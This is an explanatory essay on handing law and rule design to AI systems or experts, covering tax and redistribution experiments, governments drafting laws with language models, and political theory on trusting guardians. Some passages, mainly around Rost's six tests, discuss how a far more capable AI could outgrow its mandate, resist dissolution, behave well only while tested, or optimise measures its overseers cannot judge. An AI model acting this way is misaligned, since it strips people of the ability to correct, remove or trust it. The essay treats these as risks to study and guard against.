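The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half their coins. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. They rewarded poor players too little for generous contributions. They competed against the AI's rule under only one distribution of coins, in which the rich player had ten and the others had four each. Under the most unequal distributions, the AI's rule did no better than the liberal egalitarian one, taking 47.4 per cent of the vote.

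The rule trained on selfish players, who were rational in the textbook sense, lost to the one trained on how people really behaved. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had the majority of votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up worse off.

Koster and colleagues warned that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities, and they denied that their results supported "AI government". Their players were volunteers from Britain and the United States who could earn at most £8 and leave after half an hour. People living under a real tax system can lobby against it, emigrate or hire an accountant to reduce their taxes.

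### A tax planner against tax gamers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates taxpayers who can use some of the methods accountants use to reduce tax. In a small video-game world, they gather wood and stone, trade and build houses, and some are better builders than others. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. Both the taxpayers and the planner learn by trial and error, the taxpayers to increase their own well-being and the planner to increase a measure of social welfare.

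The planner has no information about how skilled each person is, so it cannot tax skill directly. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), also stressed that every taxpayer faces the same rates and that the planner starts without any economic theory.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish evading tax, which means hiding income, from gaming it, which means choosing when to earn. If the rate is 10 per cent on the first £50,000 a year and 50 per cent above that, a builder who finishes two £50,000 houses in the same year pays £30,000 in tax. If she waits until January to finish the second, she pays £10,000 over the two years without hiding any income. The simulated workers learned on their own to shift income between years.

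The planner still raised welfare, because it had learned alongside workers who did this. In one world with four workers, its taxes scored 8 per cent higher on a measure of total well-being than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and 12 per cent higher on a measure that multiplies equality by productivity. In a much simpler economy, where Saez's formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at the same answer.

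The training method matters more to the argument about redesign than the percentages do. Human drafters usually discover how people will game a rule after it comes into force, as British ministers did with the 10-metre boats. A planner trained this way can test a rule on simulated people, see how they exploit it, and fix the loophole before the rule applies to real people.

But it can find only the loopholes that the simulation contains. The workers in *The AI Economist* couldn't hide income, so the planner learned nothing about evasion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that the planner's advantage depends on people responding only in the ways modelled, and on how the researchers measure welfare. If simulated skippers can only land fish, the planner can't learn about high-grading. The comparison also favoured the planner somewhat, because Saez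 derived his formula for an economy without trade between workers or a succession of tax years.

Zheng and colleagues said their conclusions weren't meant for the real world. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), was also presented as a proof of concept and explicitly did not endorse its policies for actual use.

### What came after

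Both experiments used networks trained for a single game, which could not have written laws. Some of the same researchers then studied a problem closer to the fishing bay. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner a common pool of 200 units to share among four people each round. The players return as much as they like, and whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, so they have to return about 71 per cent of what they receive to keep the pool level.

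Sharing the pool equally usually emptied it, and only 5 per cent of games reached the fortieth round with all four players still active. When shares were proportional to what each person had last returned, a player who once returned nothing got nothing from then on, and no game finished with all four active. Under the learned rule, 55 per cent of games finished with all four active. The players' total takings were about 150 per cent higher than under the best of the hand-made rules, and more evenly spread than under the proportional one. The planner typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full.

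The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied this pattern. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned, where

w = (R / 200)²²

and R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 units, about a third of it goes out in equal shares, and at 180 only a tenth. In the first comparison this rule earned the players as much as the learned one. A retrained planner later beat it on total takings, but the simple rule stayed more equal, and players clearly preferred it. They found it fairer and easier to understand.

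The instructions partly explain their preference. Players under the simple rule got an explanation of how it worked, while players under the learned rule heard only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. Still, people could apply and explain the simple rule without the machine. Koster and colleagues hope that AI will inform human policymakers in this way rather than replace them.

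In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe similar work on auctions. Economists worked out how to earn the most from selling a single item more than forty years ago, but the case of two items and two bidders is still only partly solved. A neural network called RegretNet reproduced the known solutions and, where no solution is known, raised more revenue than earlier methods. The review warns that opaque algorithms may have unintended effects, and that results from a simulation are only as good as its model of people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation without controlling what anyone does in networks where each participant is also a small resource pool for its neighbours.

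Language models have also acted as the planner. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one model propose tax rates for up to a hundred simulated workers. Other models played the workers, using personal details based on US census data. The planner again improved on Saez's formula, using written proposals and no specially built network. However, no real person paid the tax or voted on it.

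### Governments that draft with AI

Governments have started using language models to draft real rules, mostly without tests of this kind. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites it as an early case and notes that the United Arab Emirates plans something similar for the whole country. The Emirates announced in 2025 that AI tools would help draft, develop and implement regulations. Under the constitution, the rulers of the seven emirates still have to ratify federal laws.

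ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's top lawyer wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said of the rules, "We want good enough." Staff would correct the drafts, and a White House office would review them. The department had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that former officials warn courts may also strike such rules down.

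The Canadian province of Alberta reportedly used AI for the first draft of its Whisky Act. *Distilled Law, Part 2*, a legal commentary from Mondaq, says officials and government lawyers kept control of revision and approval. The responsible minister chose whisky as a test partly because no lives depended on it.

The city council in Kingsland, Georgia, passed an anti-discrimination policy without being told that ChatGPT had written it. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarises an investigation by the reporter Steven Hsieh, who obtained 1,974 of the city manager's ChatGPT sessions. The manager, who had a free account, generated the policy with a single prompt, and the council approved it four days later with only the contact details changed. The manager told Hsieh that a human reviews every ordinance.

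Lawyers for the US House of Representatives have had the opposite experience of AI drafts, since they do most of the correcting. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that staffers use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the lawyers take longer to fix these bills than to write new ones. The bills cite laws that don't exist. According to a summary of Politico's reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, the people who bring the bills often can't explain what they want to achieve. Babel adds that neither chamber is known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

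These cases don't tell us much about a designer that is more capable than a good legislative lawyer. The attraction so far has mainly been speed. Speed could help with one of the main complaints about existing institutions, which is that they are slow to repair, but Kolt points out that AI systems could rewrite rules faster than people can find out what the law is.

### Scott on why planned schemes fail

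The political scientist James C. Scott spent much of *Seeing Like a State* (1998) on plans by capable people that went badly wrong. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well, partly because it fed on soil the old forest had built up, but the second did much worse. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often away from land they knew how to farm.

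Scott thought that the worst disasters needed four conditions together:

1. The state simplifies nature and society so that officials can measure and manage them.
2. Planners have far too much confidence that science can redesign human life, an outlook Scott called high modernism.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to force the plan on people.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

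The simplified plan leaves out what Scott called *metis*, the practical knowledge people gain from doing something for years in one place. Formal rules depend on it more than their authors realise. Scott mentions Paris taxi drivers who, when they have a grievance, obey every line of the traffic code and bring traffic to a standstill. He shared Hayek's respect for local knowledge but thought large markets can displace it too.

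A sufficiently capable designer could avoid some of this. States simplified partly because no ministry could track every tree or family plot. An AI system could study years of landings from every boat in the bay and find that the skippers avoid the northern end in March, even if none of them could say why. The redistribution experiment slightly supports this reply, because the rule based on real players' behaviour beat the one based on an idealised picture of them.

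The skippers may not cooperate, though, because they have a reason to misreport if their quotas depend on what they say. Better information also doesn't address the third and fourth conditions, which concern power. It could make them worse, since a government that knows every plot of land and every family can enforce a bad plan more thoroughly than the Tanzanian government could.

### Who chose the goal

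People chose the goal in all of these experiments, and that choice determined much of the result. Suppose one tax schedule produces goods worth 100 with an equality score of 0.5, and another produces 70 with a score of 0.8. A planner that multiplies the two, as the AI Economist did in some runs, chooses the second schedule, by 56 to 50. A planner told to maximise production chooses the first. A more capable planner would be better at reaching either goal, but the researchers would still have to decide which one to set.

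The same difficulty arose with real people in the common-pool experiment. Its planner was trained to maximize total takings, and in the last comparison it achieved higher takings than the simple rule, but the players still preferred the simple rule. The earlier planner was trained to win votes, and training the common-pool planner that way might have produced a different result.

The experiments also did not test whether a designer would keep to the goal that people had set. The planners had no stake in any player's winnings, and the researchers could inspect, retrain or discard the planners at any time.

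## The case that delegation only moves the question of trust

Those researchers could tell a good planner from a bad one by measuring its results. People who hand over lawmaking because they can't judge laws don't have this advantage. They still have to decide whether the designer is any good, and the obvious way to do that is to judge the designer's laws.

### The regress, step by step

Suppose the skippers of the bay cannot tell which of two quota formulas will keep the cod from collapsing, and think of letting an economist choose. A sceptic could object as follows:

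1. The skippers cannot tell good rules from bad ones, or they wouldn't need a designer.
2. It is reasonable to rely on a designer only with good grounds for thinking her capable and honest.
3. The skippers could get those grounds by judging her rules, or by asking someone else to judge her.
4. Judging her rules takes the ability they lack, by step 1.
5. Asking someone else means relying on a second expert, and step 2 applies to him too.
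6. So the skippers either look for experts on experts for ever, or stop at somebody they trust without good grounds.

This is close to Juvenal's question about guardians, except that the economist has to be competent as well as honest. A wider capability gap makes step 4 worse. If two economists disagree about how many boats use the bay, the skippers can count the boats, but they can't settle a dispute about a model of cod spawning. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) has as an epigraph John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but that the difficulty is finding out which one is wiser.

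### Choosing the guardians

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) attributes two claims to supporters of rule by guardians. The first is that some group knows better than everyone else what government should aim at and how to achieve it. The second is that this group is devoted enough to the public good to hold final power safely. Dahl doubted both claims and thought the second would not follow even if the first were true.

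In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Chile, Dahl (1985) tested the first claim against the case of nuclear weapons, where rule by experts looks especially sensible. American planners fitted missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. The Soviet Union then did the same, which made arms control harder. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. Many critics had used common sense to predict the trouble.

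A more capable designer might have predicted it too, but more capability helps less with Dahl's other example. A flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable, which epidemiology can't settle. In experiments, most people preferred the first programme but switched when the researchers worded the same choice differently, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. An AI system could at least be consistent, but it could consistently favour either caution or risk.

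As for virtue, Dahl expected guardians to abuse their power within a few years or a few generations, however worthy they were at first. He also raised practical problems. Somebody has to choose the first guardians and then their successors. If the guardians choose their own successors, an aristocracy of talent may turn into an oligarchy of birth. There also has to be a way to dismiss bad guardians. People who delegate power can take it back, but in the lecture Dahl stressed that under guardianship they give it up permanently and could recover it only through a revolution.

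He proposed a test for anyone who claimed to have the knowledge to govern. The candidate would set out policies in a dozen fields, specialists in each field would examine them, and the public would judge the performance. A sufficiently capable AI system might pass. The public would still rely on the specialists, as in step 5, although it could watch them argue with the candidate.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) criticises Dahl's arguments, including the claim that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko concludes that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing requires. That is probably true, but it doesn't help the skippers identify those people.

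Dahl's last objection applies even to ideal guardians. Only they would be free to take part in making the laws that everyone lives under.

### Reliability and authority

Estlund's point about the doctor and her patient's diet also concerns the right to rule rather than skill at ruling. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. A doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

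*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund's view, sets out the argument for rule by experts in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims. Estlund rejects the third. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the mistake behind the claim the expert/boss fallacy.

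Estlund's reason is that people can sensibly doubt who the experts are, even when the experts are real. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a government could force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. Estlund requires a justification of power to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which can include mistaken views but excludes the belief that one's own race should rule the others.

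Suppose the economist's formulas are always the best ones for the cod and the boats, and the skippers have seen enough to be sure of it. That ends the regress about her reliability. But if she imposes her formulas against the skippers' votes, she still needs a right to do so, and her perfect record doesn't give her one.

She could avoid this objection by only drafting the formulas and leaving the vote to the skippers, who would then hold the authority. This works less well as the capability gap widens, because a body that can't understand a draft may approve whatever it receives.

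The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already granted, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities boss people too. In his book, he compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials do better than chance. He argues that democracy also does better than chance, and does best among the methods that every qualified view could accept. Its authority therefore depends partly on reliability, though only up to a modest standard, and doesn't rest on numbers or on fairness alone, since tossing a coin would be just as fair.

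He also argues that rule by experts makes some people formally and permanently subject to others, while a voter who loses under majority rule may win next time. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that this defence of direct democracy carries over to representative democracy. Its citizens live under laws that a few hundred people make, though they can vote those people out.

Estlund (2019) later looked for the limits of his own objection in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a conference draft. He notes that nearly everyone accepts denying children the vote, presumably because adults are so much more competent, and asks whether a large enough gap between adults could justify something similar. He leaves the question open but doesn't think a gap is enough by itself. Someone who manages her own affairs quite well may keep control of them even if another person would do better. By that reasoning, an AI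 system wouldn't gain a claim to rule just by becoming even more capable than people, because the voters would also have to be doing badly.

### Six tests for a very capable authority

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, an April 2026 preprint by Tony Rost, contains both kinds of objection. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in mental ability. He draws six tests of authority from political theory and AI safety research, and applies them first to existing bodies.

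He then applies them to an imagined AI system that is far better than any human or institution at a broad range of government work. A constitution limits it to a defined task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human bodies can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that only one such system exists and that it is "minimally aligned", meaning that it at least tries to carry out its mandate.

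| Test | Existing body | The imagined AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does its power have a defensible basis? | A secret risk score used in criminal sentencing partly fails | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks largely pass | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators worked under narrow conditions | Depends on technical progress, though Rost calls this contested |
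| Non-domination: can the governed contest and control it? | The European Commission passes only in part | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels can't? | The EU's warning system is weak | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience: does the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 improved only modestly | Fails, but better design may help |

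A proposal must pass every test. This standard is demanding, and Rost concedes that existing bodies don't fully meet it either.

The sentencing case shows what Rost means by a failure of legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. The developer kept the program's workings secret, but a person with access could have understood them. Rost calls this opacity and thinks better tools for inspecting AI systems may fix it. He expects the imagined system to be incomprehensible, meaning that nobody could follow its reasoning even with full access. If it turned out to be only opaque, he would move legitimacy into the group that depends on technical progress.

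Rost discusses corrigibility using the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator during a crisis in 458 BC. He ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned, although the office allowed him six months. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his peers, lived among them and would have suffered for overstaying. A far more capable AI system might have no such reason to give up power.

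The European Union's warning system lets national parliaments object that a draft law belongs at national level. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a draft on the right to collective action, enough to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said this was because national governments didn't support it. The parliaments' objections may have succeeded only because the draft already lacked that support.

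Rost sees three ways an AI system that performed well could outgrow its mandate. Parliaments might keep voting it new tasks because it had done the old ones better than they could. It might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards. Or it could justify expanding into other fields by pointing to their real connections with its own, since treaties affect trade and trade affects nearly everything. Rost would guard against the first with a constitution that is hard to amend, and against the other two with crisis plans drawn up in advance and independent judges of the mandate's boundaries.

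### Why the checks fail together

A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but it still has to answer to legislators who understand monetary policy, and politicians can replace its governor. Weakness in one check needn't weaken the others. Rost argues that the checks stop being independent when the gap in capability is very wide. Legitimacy requires citizens to follow the system's reasons, accountability requires overseers to evaluate its performance, and non-domination requires the governed to notice which decisions to contest. All three weaken when people can't judge the system for themselves.

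Suppose three bodies review each new rule, and each misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same harmful rule only one time in 125. If they all rely on the same understanding of the system, and that understanding fails a fifth of the time, all three will miss one harmful rule in five, and adding a fourth body with the same understanding wouldn't help.

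The natural alternative is to ignore the reasoning and judge the system by its results. Rost thinks this is the most promising approach, but finds another regress in it. People need a good measure of success to judge results independently, and they lack the abilities needed to tell whether a measure is good. In the bay, the skippers might judge a designer by the weight of cod in the water each spring. Only the designer may know that most of the fish are too young to spawn, and that the bay will be empty in five years despite this year's healthy figure. A designer that understands the measure better than the skippers do can also optimize for it.

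Rost thinks some of these are hard but familiar design problems. Several AI systems that check each other might solve the problem of relying on one, and courts could enforce limits on a mandate. Legitimacy and non-domination are different, because theorists have yet to explain what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons, or for people to control something far more capable than they are.

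Rost's argument is conceptual, and part of its conclusion comes from a definition. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to sustain the checks that work on existing bodies, so it follows almost automatically that those checks fail when the gap is radical. He answers a related complaint, that tests from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler nobody can understand, by pointing out that the tests give mixed results on existing bodies. But people can understand all of those bodies, so the mixed results are weak evidence about the extreme case. His account of which checks share a foundation is more useful. Whether any actual AI system is far enough ahead to undermine that foundation remains a question of fact.

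He assumes that the system means well, which makes the problem easier than it might be, so the failures that remain are more troubling. But he also assumes that there is only one system, which makes the problem harder. He acknowledges that having several systems could change the results, especially on resilience and non-domination.

### When the new question is easier

The regress would rule out many things people sensibly do every day. Dahl asks whether we would rather have a theoretical physicist or a good mechanic repair our car. Most people who choose the mechanic couldn't do the repair or follow an explanation of it. They know he fixed a neighbour's car and will lose customers if he cheats them. Step 3 of the regress leaves out this kind of evidence, which is about the designer and which people can judge without knowing how to design.

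The skippers may therefore find it easier to decide whether to trust the economist than whether to trust one another. If the economist's cousin owns the two largest boats, they can learn this from the register of boats without knowing any fisheries science. In a fishery with 3,000 boats, a rule that made cheating unprofitable would also let them examine one designer instead of wondering about 3,000 skippers. They could test an AI designer in ways that no economist would tolerate, for instance by asking it to design rules for the same bay a hundred times and changing only who owns the large boats, although a system that recognised the test might behave well only while it was being tested.

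The new question needn't even be easy for delegation to pay on average. Suppose the skippers face many choices between a good rule and a bad one, and guess right half the time. They can instead hire one of two designers. The honest one chooses the good rule 95 per cent of the time and the crooked one 20 per cent. If q is the probability that the skippers hire the honest one, the chance of getting a good rule is

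0.95q + 0.2(1 − q),

which is more than a half whenever q is above 0.4. The skippers would do slightly better than guessing even if they chose between the designers by tossing a coin.

Hiring a designer is better on average, but it risks a worse outcome than guessing. Over a hundred rules, skippers who guess will end up with about fifty bad ones, while those who hire a crooked designer will end up with about eighty, all favouring the same people. In his lecture, Dahl suggested that prudence may mean choosing the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad, and by that standard the skippers should keep guessing. Hiring a designer would be safe only if they could spot a crooked one after the first few rules and dismiss her.

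For the new question to be as hard as the old one, several things must be true together:

- The governed have no evidence about the designer except its rules and explanations, which they can't assess, or whatever else they have is evidence that the designer can shape.
- Nobody of similar ability has a reason to expose it.
- The governed can't take the power back after a mistake.

The economist in the bay meets hardly any of these conditions. Rost's imagined system comes close to meeting the first because the gap is so wide, and the second because he assumes there is only one such system. Formally, it doesn't meet the third, since people can dissolve it, but he doubts they could if it resisted. People setting up such a system could partly control the last two conditions by building several systems instead of one and limiting what each could do to prevent its own removal.

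## The case that the chain of guardians can end

In a satire against marriage, written in Rome early in the second century AD, Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. A husband's old friends tell him to lock his wife in and post guards. Juvenal replies that a cunning wife will start by winning over the guards. A second set to watch the first would only give her more people to win over, and as Hurwicz remarked, nobody has an infinite supply of guards.

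Hurwicz thought this too gloomy, because people do manage to enforce many rules reasonably well. He looked for the places where the chain stops.

### Where Hurwicz thought the chain could stop

A few rules need no guard. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington State punished offenders by leaving them on an island too far out to swim from. Some auctions are similar because even the auctioneer can't profit by secretly breaking the rules. Hurwicz thought such devices were perhaps the least important part of the answer.

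Hurwicz put more weight on "intervenors", his word for people who sympathise with the rules and have enough power, money or public respect to discourage corruption among the guardians below them. He had certain judges in mind, and thought such people were rare but did exist. On his reading, Plato's optimism about guardians assumes that they are all intervenors.

Hurwicz then argued that the chain can end even if intervenors don't exist. Suppose the inspectors who enforce a safety law take bribes, and so do their supervisors. If the supervisors hold elected office, the voters can vote them out. The voters don't have to be virtuous to do this, because the law was supposed to protect them. The next supervisors have seen what happened and may behave better out of self-interest.

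Ambition can also lead unelected officials to act against corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting that ended in arrests. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

These are anecdotes, and Hurwicz called his method "casual empiricism". He also gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively. A few real cases are still enough to show that the chain can end, which Juvenal's question implies is impossible, but they don't show how often it ends well.

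### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz also suggested closing the chain into a loop. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so the chain needs no fourth guard if the watching works.

Whether it works depends on the sums each guard faces. Suppose a thief offers a guard 10 gold coins to look away. If another guard catches him, he pays a fine of 50. With a chance p of being caught, his expected fine is 50p, so he stays honest if

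50p > 10, or p > 0.2.

If each guard has a 30 per cent chance of catching the one he watches, the expected fine is 15 coins and all three refuse the bribe.

Suppose one guard is much cleverer than the others and can cut his chance of being caught to 10 per cent. His expected fine falls to 5 coins, so he takes the bribe. The owner of the treasure would have to raise the fine above 100 coins to stop him, or above 1,000 if the chance fell to 1 per cent. Myerson states the general rule, which comes from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. An official must stand to lose at least the possible gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery.

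Few people can pay a fine of a hundred times what they might steal. An employer can instead pay officials so well that they dread dismissal, which is why Myerson expects the leaders of any political system to be a very well-rewarded elite. In Becker and Stigler's theory, officials put down a bond when they take office and get it back when they retire with a clean record. Myerson points out that this tempts the ruler to convict honest officials and sell their posts again. Myerson's remedy is to have the other officials witness the trial. The ruler depends on them for his power, and if he cheats one of them, the rest stop believing his promises.

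Collusion is a worse problem than skill. If the thief pays all three guards and they all keep quiet, the chance of being caught is zero and no fine is large enough. The circle then depends on each guard's fear that another will talk. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of talking, independently of the others. A guard who joins a plot of three has two others to worry about, and the chance that at least one talks is

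1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent.

His expected fine is 9.5 coins, slightly less than the bribe, so the plot goes ahead. With a fourth guard in the circle, the chance of being fined rises to about 27 per cent and the expected fine to 13.6 coins, so nobody joins.

This is a small-scale version of Grace's argument about plotters, and it works only if the guards decide independently. If they are brothers who always decide alike, a guard who intends to keep quiet knows that the others will too, so hiring a fifth brother makes no difference.

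Myerson adds that a circle of guards cannot consist of separate pairs. To judge whether guard 2 watched guard 1 properly, guard 3 has to know what guard 1 did. Every member therefore has to know about all the others, and they have to judge each other together, as a ruling faction does. This protects the members from one another but doesn't by itself give them any reason to treat outsiders well.

### Keeping the designer away from the gains

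A guard who takes a bribe makes an illegal move in Hurwicz's true game, and anyone who sees it recognizes the offence, but an economist who writes a quota that favours her cousin breaks no rule. Several older proposals therefore try to limit what designers can gain from a bad design, so that nobody has to catch them.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted the laws to come from a lawgiver of superior intelligence who understood every human passion and felt none of them. The lawgiver would only draft the laws, and the people would have to enact them. As a warning, he cited the Roman decemvirs, ten men appointed in 451 BC both to write a legal code and to govern the city. According to tradition, the second board of decemvirs refused to step down.

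Rousseau saw a difficulty with this. People who have never lived under good laws can't easily recognise them, so argument won't persuade them, and the lawgiver may not use force. He said the great lawgivers had therefore claimed to speak for the gods. But citizens who vote for a law because they think a god dictated it do little to check it. Rousseau replied that a fraud's work would not last, but this is a weak test because bad laws can last for centuries.

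Solon had more power than Rousseau would have allowed. In 594 BC, during a debt crisis, the Athenians let him rewrite their laws. He cancelled debts and freed people whose creditors had enslaved them, then left Athens for ten years. Herodotus says he went so that nobody could make him repeal his laws, which the Athenians had sworn to keep for that long. By leaving, he also gave up the chance to apply the laws in his own favour.

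Solon's departure could not stop anyone from profiting before the laws took effect. Plutarch says that some of his friends learned of the debt cancellation in advance, borrowed heavily, bought land and kept it. He adds that Solon himself lost money he had lent, which helped to clear his name. Solon's departure also left the Athenians without their most trusted mediator. Within about five years they were too divided to choose a chief magistrate, and around 560 BC Peisistratus made himself tyrant.

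Solon left Athens after writing its laws, and a government could similarly switch off an AI drafter once the vote was over. But if half the fishing companies also use the same model for advice on the new quota, it would still influence how the law works in practice.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took the opposite approach in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their designers stay and live under the rules, but don't know what position they will hold. In the bay, suppose one quota gives each of the ten boats 10 tonnes, while another gives the two largest boats 30 tonnes each and the other eight 4 tonnes each. A skipper who owns a large boat prefers the second. A skipper who will draw one of the ten boats by lot expects

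(2 × 30 + 8 × 4) / 10 = 9.2 tonnes

from the second quota and 10 from the first, so she votes for equal shares even if she cares only about herself.

Real designers rarely draw lots. Buchanan and Tullock relied instead on the fact that a constitution governs so many future decisions that nobody can predict which side he will be on in each. They admitted that this fails in a society with sharp and lasting divisions, where people know in advance who their allies will be. The argument also gets weaker as the designer gets better at prediction, so a large capability gap weakens it. It doesn't apply to a designer that will never own a boat or eat, because that designer has no place in the bay to be uncertain about.

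Rival designers avoid some of these difficulties, because each can show the governed what is wrong with the other's work. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, delegates from Virginia proposed a legislature in which larger states would have more votes. New Jersey's delegates answered with a plan that kept one vote for each state. The small states didn't need to know more constitutional theory than James Madison to see that his Virginia plan would reduce their influence, once someone had a reason to point it out.

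However, rivals don't expose faults that benefit them both. If the owners of large boats hire one economist and the owners of small boats hire another, the economists will thoroughly expose each other's favouritism, but neither will tell the minister about high-grading if every skipper profits from it. Similarly, the enslaved people whom the delegates at Philadelphia counted in allotting representation had no plan of their own.

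### Popper's different question

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Plato had misled political theory by asking who should rule. Anyone who accepts the question will answer "the best" or "the wisest", and must then work out how to recognise them. Popper proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He cared most about whether the governed could get rid of a government without bloodshed.

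This removes much of the sceptic's regress. The skippers don't need to know in advance which economist is honest, because they can hire one, see what happens and dismiss her if it goes badly. Take the two designers from the earlier example, an honest one who chooses a bad rule 5 per cent of the time and a crooked one who does so 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the skippers find out quickly how each rule has worked, and dismiss any designer after two bad rules in a row. If b is the chance that a rule is bad, the average number of rules before dismissal is

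(1 + b) / b².

The crooked designer lasts about three rules and the honest one about 420. The skippers can tell them apart without understanding fisheries science or anyone's motives.

But this calculation depends on how soon the skippers can see the damage. If a bad rule takes twenty years to empty the bay, and the designer writes one rule a year, a crooked designer will write about 18 bad rules before the skippers dismiss her. She can also avoid dismissal by alternating good and bad rules. She will then never write two bad ones in a row, so the skippers will keep her forever, even though half her rules harm them. That is no better than guessing, but it is much better than the eighty bad rules in a hundred she would write if nobody could remove her.

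Popper's approach also requires that people can still dismiss the designer under the rules she writes. An economist who drafts quotas can't abolish the skippers' right to replace her, but somebody who drafts the constitution perhaps can. People should therefore be most reluctant to let a designer write the rules for removing her.

### Overseers who know less than the experts

Caputo takes the conditions for delegation from American administrative law, where they are meant for agencies that know more than Congress and may want something different from what it intended. These conditions let judges check an agency's procedure when they can't check its science.

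One of the cases he cites, *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), concerned a Food and Drug Administration rule that required processors to heat smoked fish to high temperatures to prevent botulism. Producers of smoked whitefish commented that this would ruin their product. The agency didn't answer them properly, and it hadn't published the scientific data it relied on, so a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against them. The judges only had to decide whether the agency had dealt with an obvious and serious objection, not what temperature makes whitefish safe.

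An agency that must give its true reasons cannot make a decision for one reason and defend it in court with another. Public comment also brings in knowledge that the experts lack, as it did with the whitefish. Caputo thinks AI systems that make governance decisions should likewise have to consider and address human comments.

He suggests keeping some questions, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, away from AI systems, or at least giving humans a large part in them. He is more willing to delegate technical choices, such as how an AI company should divide its staff and computing power among safety tests. The AI would explain its allocation, and a human would have to approve any very large shift.

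An expert shouldn't settle the limits of its own authority either. For forty years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024. According to Caputo, the Court decided that the practice gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems that AI raises. He describes the doctrine as an imperfect set of often vague rules, some of whose foundations the Supreme Court is reconsidering. Nobody has yet turned these lessons into definite rules for deciding when to delegate to an AI.

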